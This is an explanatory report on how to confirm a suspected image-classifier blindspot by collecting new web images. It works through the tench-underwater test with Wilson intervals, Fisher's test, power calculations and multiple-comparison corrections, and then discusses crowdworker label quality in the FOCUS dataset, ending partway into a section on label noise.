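# Testing a suspected image-classifier blindspot with images collected from the web

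## Why a suspected blindspot needs new images

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "zebra", "stop sign" or "tench" (a freshwater fish). Engineers train it on many pictures whose labels they know, then try it on a test set of other labelled pictures that they kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the classifier's label matches the known one. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), for example, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues compared thirteen models on 625 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The best model reached about 90% accuracy.

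A figure like that does not show which pictures make up the other 10%. They may have nothing in common, or many of them may share something a person could describe. A subgroup is all the images that match such a description, such as "stop signs partly covered by snow". A blindspot is a subgroup on which a model is markedly less accurate than on other images of the same class. The claim that a model underperforms on a described subgroup is a hypothesis, which researchers can test by collecting new images that fit the description, often from the web, and comparing the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on other images of the class.

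### How an average hides a weak subgroup

If a subgroup makes up 5% of a test set, a model can fail on every image in it and lose only five points of average accuracy. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a milder case, in which a model found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures on X-rays. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by type, and the model had found only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. On these figures, it missed about twelve fractures, and about four of them were subtle, though subtle fractures made up only 6% of the cases.

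Their example of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) is more worrying. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray, and 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set contained one. The researchers scored the model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. The model therefore did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. A drain is a spurious cue, which is something that often appears with an object and affects the model's prediction but isn't part of the object.

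An ordinary test set is bad at exposing such a cue because it usually comes from the same source as the training images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) is one of several works to point out that test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, and that average accuracy therefore overstates how well a model will do elsewhere.

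High average accuracy still hides failures in the strongest current models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent language models on 544 elementary questions, more than half of them about images. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their average probability of getting sixteen answers right, four attempts at each of four close variants of a question, was only 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The benchmark measures consistency rather than accuracy on a described subgroup, but a high average can hide failures of either kind.

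### Where hypotheses come from

People often form a hypothesis about a blindspot by looking at the model's errors. The radiologist who reviewed the pneumothorax model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, and only then labelled every pneumothorax image in the test set for drains. Other hypotheses come from explanation methods, which are meant to show what a prediction is based on. The most familiar is a heat map over the image, which is brightest where changing the pixels would most change the model's output.

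A slice discovery method automates part of the search for blindspots. It groups a model's errors into slices, sets of images that may point to a blindspot, and a person then describes what the images in each slice share. PlaneSpot, from Plumb, Johnson and colleagues' *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), compresses the model's internal representation of each image to two coordinates, adds the model's confidence as a third, and clusters the resulting points. It then ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors, so that large clusters with high error rates come first.

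Even crude clustering can help reveal a blindspot. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran a standard clustering algorithm on the pneumothorax images, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had chest drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A person looking through both clusters would have had a fair chance of noticing the difference.

### Why the images that raised the suspicion cannot confirm it

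Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is 90% accurate on images of "zebras with people". A slice discovery method, which is designed to find errors, returns the 10% that the model got wrong. Every image in this slice shows zebras with people and every prediction is wrong, so the user infers that the model has 0% accuracy on such images. If the dataset has 200 such images, the user has seen the 20 failures and none of the 180 successes.

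The user has described the slice correctly but is wrong to assume that its error rate applies to every other image that fits the description. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) treats this as a problem of incomplete slices, where a model that fails on the images an algorithm found may do well on the full set for that concept. A coherent slice doesn't rule this out, because twenty pictures of zebras with people look equally coherent whether the model fails or succeeds on the other 180 such pictures.

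Statisticians call the general error circular analysis, or "double dipping". In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) define it as using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. Their example is a researcher who groups neurons by their activity before a treatment. Even in pure noise, the quiet neurons can seem to become more active afterwards and the active ones less active, because an unusually low or high reading tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. They recommend defining the groups on one dataset and testing the prediction on another.

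A subgroup of images can look like a blindspot by chance alone. If a subgroup has 20 images in the test set and the model's true accuracy on it is 90%, the same as everywhere else, the probability that the model gets five or more wrong, and so appears to be at most 75% accurate, is about 4%. But among fifty independent subgroups of this size, none of them really weak, the probability that at least one looks this bad is about 89%, and a search for errors will rank that one at the top. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) gives the same warning about small datasets, where many subgroups that look like problems are accidents of sampling.

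Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the labels. When Kisel and colleagues had people relabel 31,250 ImageNet images, the corrected labels did not include the original one for about 14% of the images. If an image's label is wrong, a correct prediction counts as an error, and a slice discovery method may then group several such images into a slice.

### Why an explanation is not a substitute

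If an explanation method could show whether a model relies on something it should not, there might be no need to collect new images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether such methods can do this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using models in which they had deliberately planted faults. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In the training images of one class, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background, so that the model could use the cue as a shortcut to the label.

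The spurious score measures whether a model relies on its cue. It is the share of images, among those the model assigned to some other class, whose prediction switches to the cue's class when the cue is added. Models that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the cue, and models that scored below 0.1 for every cue and class served as normal models for comparison.

They then tried three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution produces heat maps. Concept activation measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. When the researchers knew the cue and could see it, heat maps and concept scores detected the tag and the stripes but struggled with the blur. An engineer who does not know about the tag has no reason to inspect images that contain it or to supply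 "hospital tag" as a concept. The scores for ordinary anatomical concepts did not differ significantly between a normal model and one that relied on the tag.

Heat maps also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag in models that did not use it. The evidence that they fail to reveal unknown cues is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. On images without the tag, three of the four heat-map methods gave visibly different maps for the normal and the tag-reliant model, with similarity scores of 0.32 to 0.42 on a scale where the researchers read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak. But a practitioner normally has only one model and no normal version to compare it with, so it is not clear how she could use the difference.

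The user study comes closer to practice. Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues and told the other group nothing. The median ratings were:

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Cue-reliant model, no warning | Cue-reliant model, warning |
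|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw an explanation rated the faulty model 3, while those who saw only predictions rated it 4. The explanations had some effect, but a 3 is noncommittal, and people who saw influential training images gave the sound model a 3 as well. Participants rejected the faulty model only when they received both a warning and concept scores.

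These are older methods, and later ones may do better. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that explanations may not show a shortcut in every instance, even when a model uses it consistently, and so summarises heat maps over many images. This revealed a shortcut that barely affected accuracy, which a comparison of accuracies would probably miss. Explanations are therefore useful as a source of hypotheses, but they do not measure how often a model fails on a subgroup, and they may not lead a user to suspect a problem they had not already thought of.

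### Describe first, then collect

In an appendix, Plumb and colleagues describe a two-step check that they call simple but labour-intensive. They designed it to compare slice discovery methods, but it works equally well for testing a single suspected blindspot.

The user first describes in words the images on which the model is suspected to fail. This rules out incoherent slices, such as a random set of errors, which has a high error rate but no common feature that anyone can describe. It also allows hypotheses from different sources to be compared. A slice discovery method returns sets of images and a heat map returns coloured pixels, so a person must turn each into a sentence, such as "the model underperforms on zebras outside", before comparing them.

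Next, somebody gathers new images, choosing them only by whether they match the sentence and without knowing how the model performs on them. This deals with the zebra problem because pictures the model gets right are as likely to be collected as pictures it gets wrong. If the true accuracy is 90%, the measured accuracy should come out near 90%. Hiding the predictions matters most for borderline pictures, since a person who can see them may count a picture as "with people" when the model got it wrong but not when the model got it right.

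Plumb and colleagues allow the images to come either from an outside source or from the dataset that the method has already searched. An outside source is better because it corrects two errors. Taking all 200 zebra pictures from the old dataset corrects the inference from 0% to 90%, but it doesn't help with a subgroup that surfaced by chance in that dataset, since the same images are counted again. Plumb and colleagues used Google Images when they tested a suspicion about photographs of tench.

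### The performance gap

The new images that match the description form the targeted image set. An accuracy of 70% on them means little by itself, because the whole class may be hard. The check therefore needs a comparison set: images of the same class, ideally collected in the same way. The performance gap is the accuracy on the comparison set minus the accuracy on the targeted image set:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(x,y)\in C}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y] \;-\; \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

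Here *C* is the comparison set, *T* is the targeted image set, *f*(*x*) is the model's label for image *x*, and *y* is the correct label. The bracketed term is 1 when the model's label is correct and 0 when it is wrong, so each half of the formula is an accuracy. A positive gap means the model is less accurate on the targeted images.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) call a hypothesis correct when the model's accuracy on new images that fit the description falls below its overall accuracy by more than a threshold the researcher chooses, such as 20 percentage points. In their example, a model is 70% accurate overall and 33% accurate on the new images, a gap of 37 points. They ran a similar check on 180 hypotheses from users and found that slice discovery methods led people to correct ones only some of the time.

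Their definition compares the subgroup with its whole class, including the subgroup itself, while Plumb and colleagues compare it with the rest of the class. If the subgroup makes up a share *s* of the class, the gap against the whole class equals (1 − *s*) times the gap against the rest. The two gaps are nearly equal for a rare subgroup, but if the subgroup makes up half the class, a 20-point gap against the rest is only a 10-point gap against the whole class.

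### Three questions that one number can blur

*Is the model worse on these images?* The performance gap answers this directly, provided that the labels are right.

To test whether the model is worse on the whole subgroup, the images have to represent all the others that fit the description, including those nobody collected. With too few images, the result depends on chance, and a skewed collection can mislead however large it is. If a search for "stop signs in snowy environments" returns mostly signs covered in snow, the performance gap applies to covered signs, and the model may have no trouble with a clear sign on a snowy road. Johnson and colleagues point out that a self-driving car company that believes its model fails in snow might delay a launch in snowy regions or pay for more driving data from them. If the model in fact handles snow well, that effort is wasted, and retraining could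 even make the model worse on other subgroups.

The feature used to describe a blindspot may not be its cause. Plumb and colleagues found that a model was less confident about cups in pictures of sports stadiums. It may have learned to expect cups near dining tables. But cups in stadium pictures are also tiny, and the standard resizing of images may leave only a few pixels of each. More stadium pictures would reproduce the gap without showing which explanation is right. Similar doubts arise on Waterbirds, a benchmark that places land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which introduces a slice discovery method that describes slices by concepts, reports that the water background alone could not explain the model's failures on land birds over water, and that misjudged features of the bird itself, such as its size and bill, also contributed.

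To find the cause, a researcher has to change the suspected feature and leave the rest of the image alone, as the spurious score does. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) gives a small example with a model that separates cats from cars. Its training pictures of cars all had a white square in one corner. The model was 98% accurate on test images with the square and 63% accurate on otherwise identical images without it.

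## Forty Google images per description: the tench test

Photographs of tench contain a cue much like the white square on the cars. Most of ImageNet's training pictures of tench show a person holding up the fish, because anglers like to pose with their catch. A classifier could therefore learn to rely on the fingers. Plumb and colleagues suspected that the real weak spot was narrower, namely tench photographed under water, and tested this with 120 pictures from Google Images. They describe the test in only a few lines of an appendix, but the numbers are small enough to work through by hand.

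### The suspicion about hands

The idea that a model needs the hands to recognize a tench comes from *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019), which introduces a tool for charting what a network has learned about a whole class. An image network passes a picture through a series of layers, each made up of channels that respond to particular features, such as an edge, fur or a face. For every training image of a class, the tool records which channels respond most strongly and which channels in the previous layer influenced them most. It then adds these records up into a graph and keeps the most important part.

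The researchers applied the tool to InceptionV1, an older ImageNet classifier. The early layers of its tench graph had many detectors for fingers, hands and people, but none for fish or water. Fish and scale detectors appeared only in a middle layer, and they responded to the body of the fish, not to its eyes, face or fins. For comparison, the researchers looked at the lionfish, which people rarely hold because its spines are venomous, and found no people detectors in its graph.

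This is good evidence that the network detects hands, but weaker evidence that its tench label depends on them. If most tench photographs contain hands, hand detectors will be among the most active channels for the class either way.

Other methods test more directly what leads a classifier to the label "tench". Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that scores small patches of a picture separately and averages the scores, which shows how much each patch contributes. It often identified tench by fingers in front of a greenish background. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) describes a method that alters a picture until a classifier gives it a chosen label. When that label was "tench", some of the altered pictures acquired fingers or even human faces. *Diffusion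 Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports the same result with a different way of altering the pictures. These results show that hands push some classifiers towards "tench", but they don't measure how much accuracy falls without hands.

### From "no hands" to "under water"

If a model relies on hands to recognise tench, its blindspot should be "tench without people holding them". Plumb and colleagues looked for this blindspot on a two-dimensional map of the tench training images. They made the map, which places similar images close together, with the compression step of PlaneSpot, their slice discovery method. They coloured each point by the model's confidence in the label "tench".

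On the map, the model did about as well on tench in a net as on tench in someone's hands. The drop came from images of tench under water, where the model's confidence averaged 84%. (It averaged 10% in another region, but the images there were mislabelled.) The researchers concluded that the description "without people holding them" was too broad and narrowed it to "tench underwater".

The map could only suggest this. It showed training images, on which a model usually does better than on new ones, and the same images had given rise to the hypothesis. So the researchers collected 40 new pictures for each of three descriptions, following their two-step check:

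| Description | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People holding tench | 40 of 40 | 100% | 91–100% |
| Tench in a net | 39 of 40 | 97.5% | 87–99.6% |
| Tench underwater | 35 of 40 | 87.5% | 74–95% |

They took these accuracies as confirmation. The intervals in the last column were added for this report and are calculated below. The account of the test doesn't give the model's architecture, so the model may not be the one in which Hohman and colleagues found the hand detectors. Some of the pictures may also have been in the training data, since ImageNet's photographs came from the web too.

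### How precise is an accuracy from forty images?

The usual error bar for an accuracy $\hat{p}$ on $n$ images, $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, is unreliable for this kind of data. For 40 correct out of 40, the term under the root is zero, so the error bar has zero width, which would mean that forty images had proved the model never fails. For 39 out of 40, the error bar extends to 102%.

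Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked such error bars on simulated tests where they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. For small tests they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, and the table uses the Wilson interval.

The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising. It calculates the expected scatter at each candidate accuracy instead of at the observed one, which leads to

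$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For tench under water, $\hat{p} = 0.875$ and $n = 40$. The numerator is 0.923 ± 0.113 and the denominator is 1.096, so the interval runs from 73.9% to 94.5%. For a perfect score, the lower end simplifies to $n/(n+z^2)$, which is 40/43.84, or 91.2%. This bound is not overly pessimistic, because a model with a true accuracy of 93% would get all forty pictures right about one time in eighteen.

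All this assumes the images are independent, and pictures from the web often aren't. A diver may post six shots of the same fish in the same pond, and a model that fails on one will probably fail on the others. If the forty pictures were twenty pairs, with a correlation of 0.5 between the outcomes in each pair, they would carry about as much information as 27 independent pictures. The simplest remedy is to take one picture per photographer or per fish. If that isn't possible, the analysis has to treat each cluster as a unit. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that allowed for the clusters gave intervals of the right width at every sample size.

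### Is the model worse under water?

Whether 35 out of 40 is worse than 40 out of 40 is a question about two groups at once. Fisher's exact test answers it by counting. The two groups contain 80 pictures and the model got five wrong, all of them under water. If being under water made no difference, the five errors could equally well have fallen on any five of the 80 pictures. The probability that all five would land in the underwater group is

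$$\frac{\binom{40}{5}}{\binom{80}{5}} = \frac{40 \cdot 39 \cdot 38 \cdot 37 \cdot 36}{80 \cdot 79 \cdot 78 \cdot 77 \cdot 76} \approx 0.027.$$

Five errors in the other group would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided p-value is twice this, about 0.055. That is just above the conventional significance threshold of 0.05.

The miss deserves little weight, because with five errors in total, even the most lopsided split gives p = 0.055, so no split could have passed. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* attributes most of the conservatism of Fisher's test, which raises false alarms less often than the nominal 5%, to this granularity. One remedy it mentions is the mid-p-value, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.027 here. Another is an unconditional exact test, which does not treat the total number of errors as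 fixed in advance. *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* notes that such tests tend to be less conservative and more powerful than Fisher's. They also give p-values below 0.05 for the tench comparison.

The result also depends heavily on single photographs. With one more underwater error, Fisher's test would have given p = 0.026; with one fewer, it would have given p = 0.12. A single picture of some other fish could make that difference.

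An interval for the performance gap is more informative than any of these p-values. The observed gap is 12.5 percentage points, and combining the two Wilson intervals gives a range of about 1 to 26 points for the true gap. A Bayesian calculation of the kind Bowyer and colleagues recommend starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. It gives a probability of about 99% that the model is less accurate on underwater tench than on tench in people's hands. So the direction of the difference is fairly clear, but its size could be anything from trivial to serious.

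### Which comparison?

Three groups can be compared in several ways, and the answers differ a good deal:

| Comparison | Accuracies | Fisher's p |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater against held | 87.5% and 100% | 0.055 |
| Underwater against net | 87.5% and 97.5% | 0.20 |
| Underwater against held and net pooled | 87.5% and 98.75% | 0.015 |
| Net and underwater pooled against held | 92.5% and 100% | 0.18 |

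A researcher who calculated all four p-values and reported only the 0.015 would mislead readers, even though every number is correct. Calculating several p-values makes it more likely that at least one will be small by chance.

Pooling the held and netted fish is legitimate here because the hypothesis is that the model does worse on underwater tench than on other tench of any kind. The map had also suggested, before the test, that the model handles held and netted fish about equally well. Held fish are far more common in the class, so pooling in equal parts misrepresents it, but this matters little when both accuracies are close to 100%. If the model had got only 32 of the 40 netted fish right, pooling would have hidden a second weak group in the comparison set.

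A pooled test is trustworthy when researchers choose it before running the model on the new pictures. Plumb and colleagues report the three accuracies without any significance test, so there is no stated plan to check the pooled test against, and its p-value of 0.015 is best read as the most favourable of several reasonable figures. An exact test of whether all three groups share one accuracy, which doesn't require singling out a group, gives about 0.046.

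Comparing the underwater and net images is the most direct way to choose between the two hypotheses, because neither group should show a person holding the fish. If the blindspot were "tench without people holding them", the model should struggle with both groups. If it were "tench underwater", the model should struggle only with the underwater images. The scores of 39 for net and 35 for underwater favor "tench underwater", but the evidence is weak (p = 0.20). A net photograph may also show a hand on the rim, which would make it a poor example of a picture without hands.

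### How many images would be enough?

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. *Statistical primer* gives an approximate formula for the number of images per group needed to tell an accuracy of $p_1$ from one of $p_2$:

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

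Here $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two accuracies. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.960 and 0.842.

Suppose the model is 95% accurate on ordinary tench. By the formula, detecting a fall to 70% takes about 35 images per group, a fall to 85% about 140, and a fall to 90% about 435. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of images needed, because the gap is squared in the formula. Fisher's test requires somewhat more images, about 43 per group for the fall to 70% and 160 for the fall to 85%.

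Forty images per description are therefore enough to detect a blindspot of around 25 points. If the true fall is ten points, the test has at best a one-in-three chance of detecting it, so a null result is only weak evidence against a fall of that size.

Small tests also exaggerate the gaps they do find. When the model gets all 40 comparison images right, Fisher's test reaches significance only if the model gets at least six of the 40 targeted images wrong, a measured gap of at least 15 points. If the true gap were ten points, every significant result of this kind would overstate it by at least half.

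If the true accuracies were 99% on held tench and 87.5% on underwater tench, close to what the test measured, about 75 images per group would give 80% power to detect the gap. A researcher who could find only a few more pictures should look for underwater ones, because most of the width of the interval for the gap comes from the underwater result of 35 correct out of 40. Accuracy on held tench is so close to 100% that it adds little uncertainty.

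### Testing many descriptions

The same appendix describes about thirty groups of images across several classes, including blond women playing sports, brown hogs, ties with teddy bears and the outsides of libraries. Plumb and colleagues report accuracy on new images only for the three tench groups. Even if every description were tested on new images, thirty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of producing at least one false alarm on a model with no blindspots.

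The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With thirty tests, a result counts as significant only if p is below 0.0017, and none of the tench comparisons comes near that. Detecting a fall from 95% to 85% at this stricter level takes about 285 images per group instead of 140.

Holm's method is a little less strict and protects equally well against false positives. It puts the p-values in order and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. Among the three comparisons that involve the underwater group on its own, the smallest p-value, 0.0155 before rounding, is just below its threshold of 0.0167. The next, 0.055, is above its threshold of 0.025. So the pooled comparison remains significant if these three are the only tests that count. Including the fourth row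 of the table lowers the first threshold to 0.0125, and then none of the comparisons is significant.

The count therefore has to include comparisons that nobody reports. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) gives an example from a ranking of nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions. The ranking has eight gaps between neighbours, but ordering nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps, each between 0.8 and 1.3 points, would have been significant without correction because the test had so many questions, but they were not significant after a Holm correction for all 36 comparisons.

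Automated searches make the problem larger. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, start with up to 32 candidate cues for each class, measure how much a multimodal model's accuracy changes with each one, and report the cue with the largest gap. For tench, the five models they tested gave four different winners:

| Model | Cue with the largest gap | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | net | 10.0 |
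| Qwen 3.5 | dock | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.2 | reed | 22.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | fishing rod | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | reed | 5.3 |

Each gap compares the 50 images that rank highest for the cue with the 50 that rank lowest. If a model were 90% accurate whatever the cue, and its 32 measured gaps were independent, the largest would average about 12 points by chance alone. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and found real signals overall. But the smaller figures in the tench row are weak evidence about any particular cue until someone tests that cue again on images that weren't used to choose it.

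### Why would tench be harder under water?

Even if the gap is real, it is modest. In controlled experiments where they deliberately trained weaknesses into models, Plumb and colleagues counted a blindspot as present only if accuracy on the class was at least 20 points lower inside it than outside. Johnson and colleagues use the same figure as an example of a threshold. A gap of 12.5 points isn't a blindspot by that standard, though the interval of 1 to 26 points includes gaps large enough to qualify.

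The cause of the gap is less certain than the gap itself. Besides lacking the angler's hands, an underwater photograph can differ from a trophy shot in several ways. The water may be murky and tint everything green or brown, and the fish may be small and far away, or facing the camera instead of lying side-on. The bank is also missing, and Brendel and Bethge found that the informative patches had both fingers and a greenish background. Any of these differences could produce five errors in forty. The results for netted fish suggest that missing hands alone are not enough, since the classifier does almost as well on them as on held fish, perhaps because they too are out of the water and close to the camera.

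Plumb and colleagues have the same doubt about ties in pictures of buses as about cups in sports stadiums. Bus drivers often wear ties, but the ties are very small in a photograph of a whole bus. Many classifiers shrink each picture to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it, so a tie 20 pixels wide in a 1,000-pixel-wide photograph shrinks to four or five. The model may associate ties with suits and offices and not with buses, or it may have too few pixels to detect the tie.

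Separating the two explanations takes pictures in which a small tie and a bus don't always come together. One could collect close-ups of drivers at the wheel, where the tie is large and the bus still visible, and distant shots of people in ties with no bus in sight. Together with ordinary portraits and ordinary bus pictures, these make four groups:

| | No bus | Bus |
|---|---|---|
| Large tie | portrait | driver at the wheel |
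| Small tie | person far away | whole bus |

Accuracy should fall from the top row to the bottom in both columns if the tie's size causes the errors, and from left to right in both rows if the setting does. A drop only in the bottom right corner would mean that the model fails only when the tie is tiny and the setting is odd. If accuracy recovered after cropping the bus pictures tightly around the tie, either explanation could account for it, because cropping enlarges the tie and also removes the bus.

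The same approach works for tench. A tench lying on grass is out of the water, but nobody is holding it. If the model does well on such pictures, missing hands alone don't explain the gap. A tench in a clear aquarium is under water, but the water isn't murky. Pictures of divers holding tench would show whether a hand helps the model recognize a fish that is otherwise hard to see, though there may not be forty of them on the web. Each new group needs as many images as the original ones. Splitting the existing forty into clear and murky water would leave about twenty in each, enough to detect only a huge difference.

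A researcher can learn more from a small collection by editing the pictures. The forty photographs of held tench can be tinted and blurred until they look like pond water, or the hands can be painted out, and the model run on both versions. Each photograph serves as its own control, so differences between fish cancel out. The appropriate test, McNemar's, uses only the pictures on which the model's answer changes between right and wrong. If the edit makes no real difference, changes in either direction are equally likely, so six changes from right to wrong with none the other way have a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.03. Two separate groups of forty, with six errors in one and none in the other, give nearly the same figure. Pairing helps when the model already gets some of the original photographs wrong, because those errors drop out of the comparison instead of adding noise.

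Painting out a hand can leave a smear that the model may react to. The researcher can check for this by painting out a same-sized patch of background in each photograph and seeing whether the model makes the same mistakes.

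## Searching for objects in unusual places: the FOCUS dataset and label noise

One person can look through 120 photographs of tench in an afternoon, but a larger test needs other people to label the images, and their mistakes affect the result. *FOCUS* ("Familiar Objects in Common and Uncommon Settings"; Kattakinda and Feizi, 2022) started from about 37,000 search results. The suspicion behind it is broader than the one about tench. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs may name the object that usually belongs in a scene and overlook the one that is there.

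The researchers joined each of ten object names to phrases such as "in fog" or "on water" and ran the combinations through image search engines. Each phrase describes a subgroup, so each search gathers candidates for a targeted image set. But a search for "plane on water" can also bring up a boat, a painting or an aircraft flying over a lake. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, therefore looked at the results and recorded the object, the time of day, the weather and the location. The finished dataset has 20,813 images, a little over half of what the searches returned. (A table heading gives 23,902, but the parts listed under it add up to the lower figure.)

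With separate labels, a picture found by searching for fog can still be labeled as a clear night on a city street if that is what it shows. Whether a setting is unusual depends on the object, so water is an ordinary setting for a ship but an unusual one for a plane.

### Checking the crowdworkers

Workers had to pass a test before they could start. Each batch of 25 images contained two check images, whose correct labels the researchers already knew. Two workers labelled each image, and the researchers then used a rule to choose between the two answers.

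Two check images give little evidence about which worker to trust. Suppose one worker labels 95% of images correctly and another 70%, and the rule is to keep the answers of whoever does better on the check images. With two check images, the better worker comes out ahead 47% of the time, the worse one 5%, and they tie 48% of the time. With five, the better worker comes out ahead 74% of the time and ties fall to 21%. Adding up each worker's scores over several batches has the same effect as using more check images.

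A common rule of thumb also suggests five check questions. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), the number of check questions should be about the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. The rule seems to come from *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, by Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, which studied estimates of continuous quantities such as prices, so it is only a rough guide for categories like "rain" and "fog". *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) advises against putting a small number of known answers in a large batch. It also says an entry test should cover the different kinds of question in the task, which for FOCUS would mean foggy and dark pictures as well as easy ones.

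More recent projects use similar, often stricter, safeguards. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), workers needed 85% on an exam, and each task had a 10% chance of being a hidden check, close to the 8% in FOCUS. The project blocked workers who failed a check or answered in under a second. *CAVE* (2025), which asked people to find anomalies in images, selected 40 workers in a trial round and collected five annotations per image.

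Extra annotations help if the workers' mistakes are independent. If each worker answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, a majority of five is right 99% of the time. With two workers and no way to tell who is better, the chosen answer is right only 90% of the time. Keeping only the images on which the two agree raises this to almost 99% but discards 18% of the images. The discarded images will disproportionately be ambiguous ones, such as those showing thin mist or early dusk, and a "fog" set without thin mist makes fog look harder for the model than it is. This is selection bias, a systematic difference between the images collected and the subgroup they are meant to represent.

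Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that a majority vote doesn't remove mistakes that workers share. If most people mistake an antelope for a deer, asking five of them won't help. Volkov and colleagues instead trained seven annotators themselves and kept in touch with them throughout, but still had to revise their guidelines repeatedly as odd cases came up.

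The workers may also be using models to do the labelling. Practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) had trouble stopping crowdworkers from using language models without permission. This would be especially damaging in a search for blindspots, because if the labelling model overlooks the same objects as the model under test, pictures of those objects are dropped or mislabelled and the results don't show the blindspot.

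### How much accuracy fell

Accuracy fell as unusual attributes accumulated, so pictures that were unusual in several respects were harder than pictures that were unusual in one. Kattakinda and Feizi tested several models, among them ResNet-50, an older ImageNet classifier, and CLIP, which learned from images and their captions to place pictures and text in one vector space. The performance gaps between usual and unusual settings, in percentage points, were:

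| Unusual attribute | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 9 | 0 |
| Weather | 23 | 17 |
| Location | 20 | 15 |

ResNet-50's gaps for weather and location reach the 20 points that Plumb and colleagues required of a blindspot. CLIP's are smaller but still large.

These scores are out of date, but the weakness remains. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) tested models that answer questions about pictures, including GPT-5. They asked 50 questions about objects that fit the scene, then asked about less expected objects using the same pictures. For example, they replaced a question about a baseball bat on a baseball field with one about a vehicle. GPT-5's F1 score, which penalises both missed and imagined objects, fell from 100 to about 61, and three other models' scores fell by about as much.

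Fifty hand-picked questions is a small sample, but GPT-5 still scored only 78.6 on a larger set of 2,000. Li and colleagues checked 300 questions of this kind by hand and found errors in 2%, far too few to explain the result. Object size is a better alternative explanation, as it was for the ties in pictures of buses, because the objects that were present but unexpected came from the half of the objects that covered less of the picture.

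### Two kinds of label noise

Label noise consists of test-set images that either lack the object or fall outside the described subgroup. These two kinds of noise have opposite effects on the performance gap.

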